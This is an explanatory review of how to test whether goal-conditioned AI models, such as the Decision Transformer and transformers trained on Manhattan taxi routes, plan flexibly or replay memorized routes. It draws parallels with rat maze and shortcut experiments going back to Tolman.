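# Behavioral tests that separate flexible goal pursuit from reuse of memorized trajectories

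## What an outcome-conditioned model does and how it might succeed

An outcome-conditioned model is a neural network trained on recorded behavior. It takes a requested outcome as part of its input and predicts the actions that go with it. The request can be a place to reach, a score to obtain or an instruction in words. Engineers have built such models to play video games, steer simulated robots and control real robot arms that fold laundry.

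A model that achieves the outcome may have computed where its actions would lead, or it may have reproduced a route that led to the same outcome in the recordings. In the second case, a single locked door could make it fail. An observer can't tell which happened from the successful run alone, because the movements are the same. Psychologists who studied rats in mazes faced this problem much earlier, and dealt with it by changing the maze after training and watching what the rat did next. The same kind of test works on models, though a pass or a failure is often harder to interpret than it seems.

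### Training on labelled records

Suppose a building has rooms S, A, B, C, G and H. Two-way doors connect S–A, A–G, S–B, B–C, C–G and C–H. The short route from S to G goes through A, and the long route goes through B and C. H is a dead end off C. Someone has recorded three *trajectories*, which are sequences of states (here, rooms) and actions (here, moves to an adjacent room). Two of them, S-A-G and S-B-C-G, are labeled G, the outcome they reached. The third, C-H, is labeled H.

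Training breaks these records into small prediction problems. Each consists of a room, the outcome that the record reached and the move that came next. "In S, outcome G" has the answer A in one record and B in the other. "In C, outcome G" has the answer G, and "in C, outcome H" has the answer H. The three records yield six such problems, and the training procedure adjusts the network until it gives the recorded answers a high probability. The network ends up with an estimate of

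p(action | history, outcome reached),

where the history is the present state and, in some models, the steps before it. If each record counts once, the best fit in S is an even split between A and B. Nothing in this procedure refers to success. The network improves by predicting what the walker did next, given where the walker ended up.

At test time the run has not ended yet, so the user puts a requested outcome where the label was in training. The network computes p(action | history, requested outcome) and outputs a move. The move changes the room, and the network receives the changed room as its next input. This repeats until the run ends.

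This works even if the walker was not trying to reach G. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) bases its method on the observation that every trajectory is a successful demonstration of how to reach the state it ended in, even if it missed its intended target. It also demonstrates how to reach every state it passed on the way, so S-B-C-G contains a route from S to C. The paper's relabelling rule takes the state and action at time t, picks a later state h steps ahead, and stores (state, action, later state, h) as a training example. By the paper's count, a trajectory of T steps gives T(T−1)/2 examples, so 50 steps give 1,225.

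Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) give the general form in *RvS*, where the outcome can be any function of the trajectory. They studied two such functions: a later state in the trajectory and the average reward over the remaining steps.

### The Decision Transformer

The best-known model of this family is the Decision Transformer, which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) presented as a replacement for conventional reinforcement learning. Conventional methods mostly learn by estimating how valuable each state or action is and passing those estimates backward from later states to earlier ones. The Decision Transformer does neither. It is a Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, trained on recorded play to predict the next action as a language model predicts the next word.

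Its outcome label is the *return-to-go*, a score that Chen and colleagues computed for every step of a record by adding up the rewards from that step to the end. Each record becomes a repeating sequence of return-to-go, state and action. The network receives the last K steps (30 or 50 in the Atari games) and predicts the action. At test time, the user sets the first return-to-go to the score they want. After each step, the program subtracts the reward just received, so the return-to-go is always the amount still needed to reach that score.

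If each step spent outside G in the six rooms earns a reward of −1, as in a small path-finding example by Chen and colleagues, S-A-G starts with a return-to-go of −2 and S-B-C-G with −3. Requesting −2 in S makes A the likely move, and requesting −3 makes B the likely move. The same network can thus produce the better or the worse walk, depending on the return requested. No walk from S can achieve a return of −1, so no record contains one, and the network's response to that request depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

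*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) reports that the first return-to-go is generally set above the highest return theoretically possible, to push the model toward better play. Chen and colleagues set it at about one to five times the best return in their Atari data. They found that requested and obtained scores were closely correlated on every task they tried, and that in Seaquest, requests beyond the best recorded episode still had some effect. On simulated walking and running tasks, where a score of 100 represents expert performance, the model averaged 74.7, compared with 63.9 for the strongest conventional method tested. The approach therefore works, at least when the test resembles the recorded data.

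### A place, a score, an instruction

A score is only one possible label. Ghosh and colleagues used goal states, so the request was the desired final state. Their tasks included moving through a two-dimensional map, opening a door with a robot arm and landing a spacecraft in a video game. *DT-JEPA* (2026) lists later variants of the Decision Transformer that take example demonstrations, future states or other statistics of a trajectory in place of the score.

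In robotics, the request is now usually a sentence. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence that receives camera images, an instruction, and a label for how good the action should be. A separate network estimates how far the task is from completion, and actions that improve on the expected progress are labeled positive and the rest negative. The robot model trains on all the labeled data, including clumsy attempts, and in use it receives the positive label with the instruction. The company reports that the system made espresso for 13 hours straight and that the method more than doubled the robot's output per hour on some of the hardest tasks. *ALIGN* (2026) reports a second robot system that also reduces its estimates to a two-valued label.

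### Why a request has any effect

Bayes' rule gives a short answer:

p(action | state, request) = p(action | state) × p(request | state, action) / p(request | state).

The first factor is habit, meaning how often the recorded subjects took this action in this state. The second is how often the requested outcome followed when they did. Requesting an outcome therefore reweights the subjects' habits by their recorded results. In room C, half of the recorded moves went to H and half to G. Every move to H had the label H, as did half of all records through C, so when H is requested, the model moves there with probability ½ × 1 / ½ = 1.

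Both records that start in room S carry the label G, so p(request | state) is already 1 there and the request doesn't change the result of the same calculation. A network that ignored the request would fit the records in S as well as one that used it. Only the records in C can train the network to connect the request with the action.

### Four explanations of success

The simplest explanation is *trajectory replay*. The model has stored whole sequences of actions and repeats one when given a familiar start and a familiar request. It does not adjust to the current state, so when it starts in S with the request G, it produces "go to A, go to G" even if the door between A and G is shut.

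A *reactive policy* is a learned rule that maps the present state and the requested outcome to an action, without computing consequences. It can start from any recorded state. If it is placed in B and asked for G, it moves to C, because recorded walkers in B did so. The best reason to take this explanation seriously is a result from Emmons and colleagues. They gave a plain two-layer network only the present state and the request, and it was competitive with Transformers and with methods that estimate values in every group of tasks they tried. A network without access to its own earlier steps can't easily keep its place in a stored sequence, and two layers leave little room for working out consequences several moves ahead. However, some models do much worse without the history. When Chen and colleagues gave their Decision Transformer only the present step, its score fell from 267.5 to 73.9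 in the game Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 in Pong, where 100 is a professional player's score. They guess that the history helps the model identify which of the recorded players, good or bad, it should continue. If so, the model needs more than the present state, but it still doesn't have to compute consequences.

A model might instead use stored knowledge of which states tend to follow which under past behavior, and pick the move that has usually been followed by the requested outcome. This stored knowledge is called a *predictive map*, or successor representation.

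*Planning* means choosing actions by working out their consequences from knowledge of the environment. It needs a *world model*, an internal representation of the environment's states and how actions change them. A planner in S that is asked to reach H can combine the facts that S opens onto B, B onto C, and C onto H, and go to B, even though nobody has ever walked from S to H.

The Trajectory Transformer, a close relative of the Decision Transformer from the same year, plans explicitly. It models whole trajectories and chooses among them by beam search, which extends several candidate sequences at once and keeps only the most promising (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). The Decision Transformer has no such search, so any planning would have to happen inside its layers. That is possible in principle. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness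 in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid mazes, and decoded from its internal activity a rough map of the maze and sequences of several coming moves. But GPT-OSS-20B is a general language model that reasons in text before each move, so it is a poor guide to a small network trained only on recorded play.

The explanations can also mix. A model could plan in one part of a building and replay in another.

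### Why the score does not tell them apart

All four systems reach G 100 percent of the time when they start in S and G is requested. Replay repeats one of the two stored walks. The reactive policy looks up an action for S, then for A or B, and so on. The predictive map favors a move that has led to G before, and the planner works out a route.

Requiring the *shortest* route doesn't help much, because the data may already contain it and the request may select it. Chen and colleagues tested the Decision Transformer on a task where it had to pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room and open a door in another. After training on 10,000 episodes of random movement, it succeeded 94.6 percent of the time with nearly optimal paths. But an ordinary copying network, trained only on the successful episodes and given no request, succeeded 95.1 percent of the time, so the Decision Transformer could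 have succeeded without reasoning about keys and doors. Across their simulated robot tasks, copying the best tenth of the data scored an average of 56.7 and the Decision Transformer 56.1. The Atari results were different. In Pong, copying the best tenth scored 2.5 and the Decision Transformer 106.1. The Atari dataset was small, and the model evidently learned from the weaker episodes too. This rules out simple copying of the best episodes there, but not the other explanations.

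Their path-finding example comes closer to separating the explanations. The model trained on 1,000 random walks through a network of 20 points and then produced near-shortest paths to the goal. Replay of a single training walk could explain most of these paths, but not the 15.8 percent that appeared nowhere in the training data, even as part of a longer walk. A reactive policy could explain those without any foresight, since following a good rule at each point will produce new combinations of steps.

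Robot models are an even more extreme case, because they can succeed without receiving the request. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot model with the instruction hidden and compared it with the normal version on the four parts of LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks.

| Part of LIBERO | Success with the instruction | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
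| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In Spatial, Object and Long, each scene goes with one task, so a model can identify the task from the picture alone. In Goal, the same bowls, stove and drawer serve for several tasks, and the model without instructions cannot tell which one the user wants. This is the same situation as in rooms S and C. Anyone who had looked only at the Object results would have credited both models equally with following instructions, even though one of them never received any.

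### What the later tests change

Each of the main tests alters one thing about the building after training is over:

- Close the door A–G, so that the short recorded route fails.
- Start the model in B with the request G.
- Request H from S, a combination that no record contains.
- Make the exit from A lead to H, so that a familiar move has a new result.

### Three conditions of a fair test

A *probe trial* tests a subject in a changed situation before the subject can learn from it.

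The solution must be absent from training, and a standard benchmark failed this requirement for years. Researchers used its simulated mazes to check whether models can join pieces of separate records into a new route. *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the pairs of start and goal in the test were already in the training records, so high scores need not show any joining. Tests in the six rooms can have similar flaws. Starting in B with the request G is new to a model that replays whole walks from S, but this test can expose only replay, because B-C-G is the end of a record and a reactive policy has the right answer for each room along it. When the door between A and G is closed, a model that sets out from S toward B may simply be repeating its other record. The model's behavior in A, at the closed door, is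 more informative because the way to G is now A-S-B-C-G, and no record contains a move from A to S.

The model must have the information needed for the solution. None of the three records shows anyone going back through a door, so those records alone give a model no evidence that it can go from A back to S. The tester has to supply that fact, in the input or in other training. The same applies to the rerouted exit from A. Without evidence of the change, even a perfect planner will walk into A when the request is G, and this should not count against it. The test from S is informative only if the model has already had such evidence, for example a separate record of a move from A to H.

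The tester must score the model's first response, before the model has had a chance to learn. A model that reaches G only after twenty attempts may have learned a new habit in the meantime. Freezing the network's parameters does not fully prevent this, because a Decision Transformer receives its own recent steps as input, and a failed move among them gives it information about the new situation. A first response can also be right by luck. S has two doors, so a guess is right half the time, and a convincing result needs many buildings or rooms with many doors.

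A model may fail even a fair probe because it lacks ability rather than a goal. Arghal and colleagues point to this *capability confound* as their reason for letting their language model see the whole maze. With only a partial view, even leading models retraced their steps, and it was hard to tell whether they were failing to pursue the target or losing track of where they were. Their model also made more wrong moves as the mazes grew larger and more cluttered, although its assigned goal stayed the same. A failed detour is therefore weak evidence against goal pursuit unless the same model can complete a familiar route of the same length.

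Arghal and colleagues note that no established method exists for attributing goals to such systems. A modest working definition is enough to interpret a pass on these tests. A system has a goal if its behavior adjusts to bring about the same outcome when circumstances change. This definition does not require an inner representation of the outcome or something like wanting it, as some stronger definitions do. A system can also meet it to a greater or lesser degree, since it may adjust to a new starting point but not to a closed door.

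## Blocked routes and new shortcuts in animal mazes

Psychologists were already blocking the routes of trained rats in the 1920s. Blocking a route distinguishes habit from knowledge of the maze only if the two would lead the rat to take different paths. In 1930, Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik used a maze that met this condition. Three paths of different lengths led to one food box. The two shorter paths shared a final stretch, which the longest path bypassed. The rats learned all three paths before the test.

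When the shortest path was blocked before its junction with the middle path, the rats took the middle path, which was still open. A rat that tries its paths in order of preference would do the same. If the block is instead after the junction, on the stretch the two paths share, the rat runs down the shortest path, meets the block and comes back. A rat acting on habit would then try the middle path, its second favorite. A rat using a predictive map would too, because the middle path led to food on past runs. The rat has a reason to skip the middle path only if it knows that this path runs into the same block. Singer, Abroms and Zentall (2006), in *Formation of a Simple Cognitive Map by Rats*, report that the rats went directly to the longest path.

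Singer and colleagues add that Tolman and Honzik never tested whether the rats could choose a new path. Every rat had already run the longest path to food, so to choose among the routes it knew, it only needed to know that some of them overlapped.

### How association can pick the right route

An animal may not even need to know anything about the layout to choose correctly among familiar paths. The psychologist Clark Hull argued this in 1935 about similar experiments by N. R. F. Maier, whose rats got around a barrier by combining parts of a maze they had learned separately. *A Gestalt Versus a Stimulus Response Analysis of Reasoning in the Rat* (Graziano, 1956) explains Hull's argument with a simplified maze. Three alleys lead from a start box, one to a food box and two to water boxes. Another alley leads from one of the water boxes to the food.

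Hungry rats first learn to run to the food from the start box and from the one water box that connects to it. Then the same rats, thirsty but well fed, learn to run from the start box to both water boxes. In the test they are hungry again, and the direct alley to the food is shut. They can still reach the food by running from the start box to the connected water box and then on to the food, two runs they have learned separately but never combined.

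Hull's explanation does not require the rats to reason. Because hungry rats ran from the connected water box to food, the sight of that box came to trigger small preparatory eating responses. These responses occur again when a thirsty rat enters the box, and the water strengthens them. After enough runs, the alley leading to the box also triggers them, and finally so does the choice point in the start box. At the test, hunger evokes the responses, which make the rat more likely to take the correct alley.

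Hull's explanation works only if the rats learned the food runs first. If they learn the water runs first, the connected box does not yet trigger eating responses that could spread back to the start. If rats trained in this order still choose the connected box, Hull's explanation is ruled out, and they must have combined the two runs in some other way.

### The sunburst maze

A path that the rat has never walked avoids much of this trouble, because the rat has had no chance to form a habit of taking it. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) used this idea in the best-known shortcut experiment, reported in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*. They defined a rat as expecting food at a place if it takes the path that points straight there when the trained path is blocked and others are open. They wanted a stricter test than whether a hungry rat runs down the path it was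 trained on, because a theory of pure habit predicts that too.

The apparatus began with a round table three feet across. The rat entered from a starting path and crossed the table straight into a walled alley. The route then turned left, right and right again before a final straight section of five feet led to the food. A desk lamp with a 5-watt bulb, the only light in the room, stood six inches behind the food box and pointed back down the final section. Each of the 56 rats ran the full route five times over two days.

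On the test day, the experimenters blocked the alley, removed the food box and the rest of the route, and set 18 new paths around the table, 10 degrees apart. Path 6 ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. Three rats made no choice within six minutes. Of the 53 that did choose, 19 (36 percent) took path 6. The second most common choice was path 1, the outermost path on the food's side, which nine rats took. Only 9 percent took either of the two paths closest to the blocked alley, which a rat relying on habit might prefer.

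Tolman and colleagues concluded that the rats had learned where the food was, independently of the route to it. They compared the rats to a person who knows there is bread in the kitchen and can get there from a new starting point. They thought the rats that missed the shortcut needed a few more days of training.

### Problems with the 1946 experiment

The room was too small for 18 full-length paths, so the six on the left were only two feet long, while the others were six feet long. Tolman and colleagues excluded the short paths from the results. Eight rats chose one of them first, and the published figures count a later choice for those rats. Because the short paths led away from the food, excluding them shifts the totals toward the food, but not by enough to explain the result. Four of the eight rats went on to choose path 1, so at most four could have gone on to choose path 6. That leaves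 at least 15 rats that chose path 6 first. If the rats had chosen at random among all 18 paths, about three would have done so.

The scoring is a more serious problem. A choice counted only when the rat ran to the end of a path, which took three minutes and 28 seconds on average and at least 85 seconds. By then every rat had gone around the edge of the table and tried more than one other path. None of the paths had food on it, so rewards can't have taught the rats which one to choose. But the rats could have compared the views, which matters because of the lamp.

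A rat that simply runs toward a light behind the food, called a *beacon*, will look as if it knows where the food is. Tolman and colleagues anticipated this objection. The rats had run straight at the lamp in training, but from path 6 it stood 50 degrees to one side. The view was nearly the same from paths 5 and 7, where the lamp stood at 40 and 60 degrees, yet only five rats chose path 5 or 7. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, reply that the rats had time to sample the paths and pick the one that best matched the view from training. They add that nobody knows how bright the lamp looked from each path. The experiment lacked the obvious control of moving the lamp away from the food.

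Later laboratories did move the lamp, and their rats mostly ignored it. In the clearest case, Gentry, Brown and Lee (1948) put the food and the lamp on one side of the table and started the trained route from the opposite side. When the route was blocked, most of the rats took paths next to it, directly away from the lamp. So the lamp probably didn't draw the rats in 1946, although nobody can rule it out without the missing control. Duvelle and Grieves suggest that the rats may have been drawn to their home cages instead. A year after the 1946 experiment, in the same laboratory, Ritchie found that rats in a different maze were orienting toward their home cages, which were in the room. The 1946 paper doesn't include the location of the cages.

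### Thirteen studies and 47 experiments

Duvelle and Grieves collected every published study that used the sunburst maze. The 13 studies, including the original, contained 47 experiments. They classified each experiment by the kind of path its subjects chose most often, provided that subjects chose it more often than chance would predict. To estimate chance, they simulated the same number of random choices 1,000 times, and the real share had to exceed the simulated average by 1.96 standard deviations. In the original 1946 experiment, with 53 rats and 12 scored paths, random choice would give each path an average of 8.3 percent with a standard deviation of about 3.8 points, so the threshold is about 16 percent. Path 6, at 36 percent, is far above the threshold, and path 1, at 17 percent, is just above it.

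| Most chosen path | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| Next to the trained path | 32% |
| No path above chance | 26% |
| The shortcut | 17% |
| A path with nothing special about it | 13% |
| An outermost path | 6% |
| A path picked out by a light | 6% |

Eight of the 47 experiments (17 percent) found the effect, including the original. The other seven include a group of four blind rats, an experiment in which the shortcut also lay next to the trained path, and groups of people who could see a light near the goal. None of the six studies from the first 20 years after 1946 found the effect. The true share may be lower than 17 percent, because ties were counted as favoring the shortcut and failed replications are less likely to be published. But some of the failures are weak evidence. One group had only five rats, and a group that small can easily miss the threshold even if the preference is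 real.

Duvelle and Grieves looked for a difference that would explain why the original experiment succeeded and found none. Two later teams closely copied the apparatus and training schedule and still saw no shortcutting. Some other teams trained their rats for much longer, which could matter because overtraining can shift an animal from map-based navigation to a remembered series of turns (Wijnen, Genzel and van der Meij, 2024, *Rodent maze studies*). But longer training can't explain why the two teams that kept to the original schedule failed. The 1946 rats also came from strains that Robert Tryon had bred for good or poor maze learning, and no one has tested those strains again. The good and poor learners took the shortcut about equally often (ten rats and nine), so the breeding seems unlikely to explain the result.

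### What the subjects did instead

Rats most often chose a path next to the blocked one. The most likely explanation is a reactive policy, in which the rat has learned to leave the table in a certain direction and takes the closest exit when that one is shut. A rat might also choose a neighboring path because it plans to rejoin its old route beyond the block. In most of these mazes, one of the two neighboring paths was more likely to cross the old route, so a rat with this plan should prefer it, but Duvelle and Grieves found no such preference across all the experiments. Rats also chose neighboring paths that led away from the food, even when transparent walls let them see this.

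This habit looks like shortcut-taking whenever the shortcut is next to the trained path, as it was in a 1979 study by Harley. In her first experiment, 12 of 17 rats took the shortcut, but in her second only 15 of 34 did, and most of the rest took the neighboring path on the other side of the trained path. By publication she had tested 126 normal rats, and over 90 percent had chosen one of the two neighboring paths.

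The outermost paths attracted rats because rats tend to explore along edges and, in one apparatus, because those paths were also the darkest. When an experimenter moved the light in that apparatus, the rats switched to whichever outer path was now darker. A rat might also take an outer path by continuing its memorized sequence of turns, which would be trajectory replay. In the 1946 study, the next turn after the alley was to the left, so a rat replaying its route would have gone left, away from the food. Only eight rats chose any of the short paths on that side, so few can have been replaying the route. Across all the studies, the outer path that matched the first trained turn had no significant advantage, so the evidence for replay is weak.

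In a quarter of the experiments, the rats chose no path more often than expected by chance, and this result is the hardest to interpret. The sunburst paths were new to the rats in every study but Harley's, and a strange place can make a rat explore or freeze instead of looking for food. In one replication, 53 percent of the rats never made a final choice. Even a rat that knew exactly where the food had been might behave this way. The paths have to be new for the test to be valid, but their newness can keep a rat from using what it knows.

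### Finding the direction without a map

A rat can also find the correct path by *path integration*, which means keeping a running sum of its own movements. By the lengths Tolman and colleagues give, the trained route went 54 inches forward from the center of the table, 18 inches left and 60 inches right. That adds up to 54 inches forward and 42 inches right, or about 38 degrees right of straight ahead. Path 6 lay at 40 degrees, so a rat could choose it without learning how the places in the room relate to one another. The four blind rats' shortcuts fit this explanation well, since they could not see distant landmarks.

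The 1946 result fits it less well. Small errors add up in such a sum, so the choices should spread to the paths next to the correct one. Random choice alone would have put about nine rats on paths 5 and 7, but only five went there. An imprecise map would also spread the choices, so the sharp peak at path 6 is unexpected under either account.

Whether path integration should count as a pass depends on what the experiment is meant to show. Success through path integration is poor evidence that a rat has a map of its surroundings. But the rat still changes its movements to reach the same place when the old route is blocked, which meets the earlier working definition of having a goal.

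### People in the same maze

Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, rebuilt the maze in virtual reality and had 60 people search it for a packet of potato chips. Each person followed the trained route seven times and was then tested with the alley blocked and 18 new paths open. One group had no lamp, one had a lamp near the goal throughout, and one had a lamp that was moved to the opposite side for the test.

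Without a lamp, people tended to choose paths next to the blocked one. With a fixed lamp, their choices shifted toward the goal, although only 20 percent took path 6 itself, compared with 36 percent of Tolman's rats. When the lamp moved, people neither followed it nor headed for the goal. They should have followed it if the fixed lamp had worked purely as a beacon, so the lamp seems to have helped only while it stood where people remembered it.

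Wilson and Wilson then put their subjects back in the training maze and had them point to the goal. The average error was between 26 and 33 degrees across groups, compared with 90 degrees for random pointing. People without a lamp pointed about as well as the others, so they knew roughly where the goal was even though they had not walked that way. An error of 30 degrees also spans three paths, so even someone who walked exactly where they would have pointed could easily miss path 6.

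The maps that people drew afterward suggest another reason for the misses. Most were fairly accurate, but people tended to draw the last run about as long as the earlier ones. In the 1946 layout, that mistake would make the left and right stretches cancel out and put the goal straight ahead, behind the blocked alley. Someone following such a map would choose a path next to the alley, believing it was the shortcut. Wilson and Wilson doubt that people did this, because the quality of a person's map barely correlated with the path they chose. But 62 percent of the maps received the same score, four out of five, and with so little variation a correlation would be hard to detect. Their better argument is that all three groups drew similar maps but chose different paths.

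Doner, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found similar results in three further virtual experiments, reported in *Evidence for flexible navigation strategies during spatial learning involving path choices*. People followed the learned route or headed for the light. Adding distant landmarks hardly changed the share who took the shortcut, from 13.2 to 13.6 percent by Duvelle and Grieves's figures. Better feedback from the subjects' own movement did not change the overall result either. Unlike Wilson and Wilson's subjects, many followed the light when it moved.

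Brain recordings also show that rats can keep their sense of direction and still not choose the shortcut. Muir and Taube (2004) recorded head-direction cells, neurons that fire when the animal faces a particular way, in four rats. The cells' preferred direction shifted by less than one degree on average between training and test, yet the rats took the shortcut first in only one of 16 sessions. A lost sense of direction therefore doesn't explain their failure. Duvelle and Grieves suggest that the problem may lie with place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular spot and probably underlie its map. Place cells often change their firing pattern when the shape of the surroundings changes. If that happens when the new paths appear, the map from training may be of little use in the test.

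### Better evidence for flexible routes

If changing the maze disrupts the map, a better test would change less of the maze. Singer and colleagues came closer to this in 2006 with a maze that had three arms, each ending in a box, and alleys between the boxes that stayed shut during training. Each rat learned that the middle box and one side box held food. In the test, the experimenters closed the side arms and opened the alleys, so a rat in the middle box could choose between two alleys it had never walked, one toward the side box with food and the other toward the side box without.

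When all the arms looked alike, the rats chose correctly 49 percent of the time, no better than chance. In a second experiment, one side arm was lined with sheet metal and the other with wire mesh. On the first test, 15 of the 20 rats chose correctly (p = 0.037). The rats couldn't see the linings from the middle box, so the linings can't have served as beacons. A translucent cover hid the rest of the room, and food under a false floor gave both side boxes the same smell.

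Singer and colleagues argue that path integration can't explain this, because it should have worked equally well in the first experiment, where the rats failed. Differences other than the linings weaken their argument. The rats in the second experiment also had 30 extra training runs and were shut in for 30 seconds whenever they entered the wrong arm, so some may have learned which box to avoid. That would still be knowledge of where the boxes were, but the linings may not have produced it.

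Dogs have also taken new shortcuts in an open field. In a 1987 experiment that Singer and colleagues describe, the experimenters led each dog to one hidden piece of food and back to the start, then to another piece farther away and back. Once released, the dogs ran to the nearer food and from there straight to the other, along a line they had never walked. Because nobody can remove every landmark from a field, the dogs may have been heading for something they could see. Landmarks may also explain a well-known report of honeybees taking new shortcuts between feeding sites, since in later work the bees did so only when they could see prominent landmarks at one of the sites.

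Duvelle and Grieves conclude that animals generally don't take a shortcut unless they have been along it before. In 2013, Grieves and another colleague found that rats failed to take a new shortcut but could use one they had previously experienced. Results from the two Tolman mazes fit this conclusion. Rats chose well among paths they knew in the 1930 maze, but since 1946 rats facing 18 unknown paths have mostly failed. Duvelle and Grieves don't take this as a case against cognitive maps in general, which they think other behavioral and brain evidence supports.

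### Controls for a shortcut test

The most basic control is to remove any beacon near the goal, or to move it before the test so that the beacon and the goal point to different paths. The experimenter must also check for unintended beacons. In a 1948 version with a new starting point, Ritchie's rats mostly took an outer path on the food's side, probably because they were heading for a lit wall. In a preliminary test without the lit wall, rats showed no preference. Goal coordinates in a model's input can also act as a beacon, because the model can get around many simple blocks by moving to whichever spot is closer to the goal, without any knowledge of the layout.

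Experiments need to balance left and right turns. Several of the replications did this by training half the rats with the food on the left and half with it on the right, so that any general preference for right turns would cancel out across the two groups. The shortcut should also lie well away from the trained path and from the direction of the first trained turn, so that neither habit leads a rat to it by accident.

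Dividing 100 percent by the number of paths gives only a rough chance level. Untrained rats also favored the paths next to the alley in one study and the dark outer paths in another. An untrained group shows how often the apparatus alone leads subjects to choose the shortcut, and the trained group has to choose it more often than that. For a model, the equivalent is a copy trained on records with no information about the goal.

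The last control concerns what counts as a choice. Some replications counted a choice once the rat was one foot into a six-foot path, while others required it to travel the whole length, and a rat can explore several paths before it meets the stricter rule. Recording both the first path entered and the first path completed avoids having to pick one rule. Singer and colleagues tested each rat nine times and put food in both side boxes so that the rats could not learn the correct answer from the tests. This also meant that rats found food after a wrong choice, and their success rate fell from 75 percent on the first test to 62.4 percent over all nine.

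## Forced detours in a transformer trained on city routes

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan and then forced them off course. Many of the routes failed, and the team concluded that the models had not learned the street map. Two years later, another team found an accurate map inside one of these models.

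### Predicting the next turn

The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and each street leaves its intersection in one of eight compass directions. A ride lists the origin and destination, then one compass direction per move, then an end marker. The model predicts each item from the items before it, so the destination acts as the requested outcome. Unlike the Decision Transformer, this model never receives the current state, so it has to infer the taxi's position from the origin and the moves so far.

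Vafa and colleagues made three sets of training rides. The first contains 2.9 million shortest routes between real pickup and dropoff points. The second contains 31 million routes that are shortest when random traffic delays are added to the street lengths. The third contains 91 million random walks, which take a random street at every intersection for up to 100 moves. Because a random walk has no intended destination, they labelled each one with the place where it ended, as in the relabelling method of Ghosh and colleagues. They trained a network with 89 million parameters on the shortest routes and one with 1.5 billion on each of the other two sets.

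The team then tested each model on origin-destination pairs absent from its training rides. Between 96 and 99 percent of the resulting rides were valid, meaning every turn followed a real street and the ride ended at the destination. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 percent of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, because any stretch of a shortest route is itself a shortest route, and many of the test routes probably lay inside longer training rides.

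### Forcing a turn

On a detour ride, the model receives an origin and a destination and proposes its most likely next turn. With a fixed probability, the tester replaces this turn with a different legal turn, one that follows an existing street. The replacement is either chosen at random or is the legal turn that the model rates least likely. The tester adds the replacement to the list of past turns, the model predicts the next turn from the updated list, and the procedure repeats. The tester makes only replacements that leave the destination reachable within the 100-move limit.

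The table gives the share of valid rides when the substitutes were random.

| Training rides | No forced turns | 1% forced | 10% forced | 50% forced | 75% forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

When the tester forced the least likely turn 75 percent of the time, the score of the random-walk model fell to 51 percent.

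In the first row, a 1 percent chance of a forced turn at each move lowered the share of valid rides by 30 points. The shortest routes average about 39 moves, so roughly a third of the rides would include a forced turn, and almost all of those seem to have failed. Trajectory replay would produce this result, but a less rigid model might fail too, because the training data contains only shortest routes and no examples of a driver recovering from a mistake. A history with a wrong turn in it usually isn't the beginning of a shortest route, so it differs from the histories in the training data.

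Random turns are normal for the random-walk model because it was trained on them. It still reached its destination 97 percent of the time when half of its turns were chosen at random, which meets the working definition of having a goal. But a reactive policy could do the same. The city has about 21 million combinations of intersection and destination, and the random walks contain 4.7 billion items, so the average combination occurs more than 200 times in training. The testers excluded only combinations of *origin* and destination. After a forced turn, the taxi is usually at an intersection that the model has already seen paired with that destination, and a learned rule for that pairing is enough to choose the next turn.

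The test also differs from the maze experiments because no streets close. A forced turn changes only the taxi's position, so the model has to find a way to the destination from there but never has to infer that a familiar route no longer exists.

### Two routes to the same corner

Predicting legal turns is only weak evidence that a model tracks its position. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of Connect Four that has seven columns, each 1,000 slots high. A move is legal unless its column is full, so a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes legal moves in more than 99 percent of positions. All three Manhattan models scored almost perfectly on the equivalent test.

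Their *compression test* is more demanding. If two taxis reach the same intersection by different routes and have the same destination, the same continuations are open to both. The testers generate two such routes of equal length, give the model the first, and sample 30 complete continuations. The pair passes only if the model, when given the second route, assigns every turn in those continuations a probability above 1 percent. A companion *distinction test* uses two different situations and checks whether the model identifies the continuations that are legal in only one of them.

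The model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 on compression, the one trained with traffic scored 0.05 and the random-walk model scored 0.50, where a perfect map would score 1. The random-walk model detected essentially all of the differences in the distinction test, while the shortest-route model detected 20 percent and the traffic model 24 percent.

The compression test is strict. A pair often has to agree on more than a thousand turns, so a score of 0.50 does not mean that the model confuses half of the city's corners. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the first turn of each continuation, the random-walk model scored 100 percent. Its score also depends heavily on the minimum probability required for each turn. It drops to 0.16 when that threshold is 10 percent and rises to 0.79 when it is one in ten thousand. At one in a million the score reaches 0.99, but the model then accepts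 so many turns that it catches only 11 percent of the differences in the distinction test. No threshold therefore gives it high scores on every test.

### A map drawn from the rides

Vafa and colleagues sampled 6,400 routes from each model and wrote a program to draw the street map those routes implied. The program starts with the real intersections and draws the real streets wherever a route follows them. When a route makes an impossible turn, the program adds a made-up street in that direction and picks the endpoint that lets the rest of the route continue for as long as possible. It can't add streets longer than half a mile or give an intersection more than four exits.

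The map from the random-walk model had streets labeled northwest that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others. Even with invented streets, the program could not fit 1,987 of the rides. A control map was built from correct rides, some of them corrupted with random errors to match the model's rate of invalid rides. It looked much closer to the real Manhattan, so occasional random errors could not explain the flaws in the model's map.

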